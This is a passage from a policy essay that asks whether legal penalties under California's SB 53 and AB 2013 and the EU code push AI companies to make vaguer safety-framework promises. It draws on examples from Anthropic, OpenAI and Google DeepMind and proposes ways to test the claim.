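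### Do penalties make promises vaguer?

A company's lawyers can protect it from these laws by getting it to promise less. For example, they can replace "we will stop training", which a prosecutor can check, with "we may consider a range of responses", which almost any action would satisfy. SB 53 could penalize a company that breaks its own strict rule once, but not a rival that always follows a weak one.

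Honest warnings can carry a legal risk too. In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with executives' own statements about the danger, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. Whatever the case's merits, it gives company lawyers a reason to tell executives to stop giving such estimates.

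Companies' frameworks only partly support this worry. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" throughout frameworks published before SB 53 took effect, so legal penalties cannot be the only cause of vague wording. In February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law, Google DeepMind had also made its protocols depend on its rivals' conduct.

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the objection better. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and it had already published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with the law. OpenAI published a separate framework for the same purpose in May 2026. Companies can therefore put their legal obligations in one document and their more ambitious promises in another, where SB 53's duty to follow a framework may not apply to them. This protects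 the ambitious promises from lawyers, but it leaves the public to work out which document binds the company.

OpenAI's legal document added tiers for loss of control, making it more specific in that respect than its voluntary one. This detail allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of violating the document. The law will have worked if OpenAI keeps the tiers in its next version and starts publishing the results, but if it drops them, the case will be a good example of liability making promises weaker.

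Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe the data used to train their models. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI and Anthropic responded with disclosures that appear high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so the companies may have done what it requires.

Researchers could test the objection by comparing successive versions of each framework, counting how many rules use "will", how many use "may", and how many contain a number or a date. They could then compare companies above SB 53's revenue threshold with smaller developers, which do not have to publish a framework. The law would be a likely cause only if the large companies became vaguer than the small ones.

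The public can still learn something from weakened promises if trustworthy and untrustworthy companies weaken them at different rates. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 companies were trustworthy and all 100 promised to stop at a dangerous threshold. Suppose a new penalty leads half of them to change "will" to "may", while 42 of the trustworthy companies and 8 of the others keep "will". Now 84% of the companies that kept "will" are trustworthy, compared with 36% of those that switched. The public has fewer firm promises but can learn more from each one. If lawyers give both kinds of company the same advice, however, the public loses firm promises without learning anything about which companies to trust.

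Legislators can limit the damage by setting a minimum. SB 53 sets one only for the subjects a framework must cover. The European code goes further by asking signatories to define measurable levels of risk and say what they will do at each, but it applies only to companies that sign.

### Whether the choice is still voluntary

Large developers in California have to publish a safety framework, but they still choose how strict it is. A company that voluntarily adopts a demanding rule, knowing the Attorney General can fine it for breaking that rule, gives better evidence of its intentions than one that made the same promise before the law existed. But a fine of $1 million adds only a little to that evidence.

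The European code is voluntary in that a company may refuse to sign it without breaking the law, as Meta did. But a company's signature is less informative than that freedom suggests, because signatories and non-signatories have the same underlying duties and face the same maximum fine. A company may sign because it finds the code the cheapest way to comply with the law. The public would learn more if the Commission regularly named the signatories that had followed the code and those that had not.
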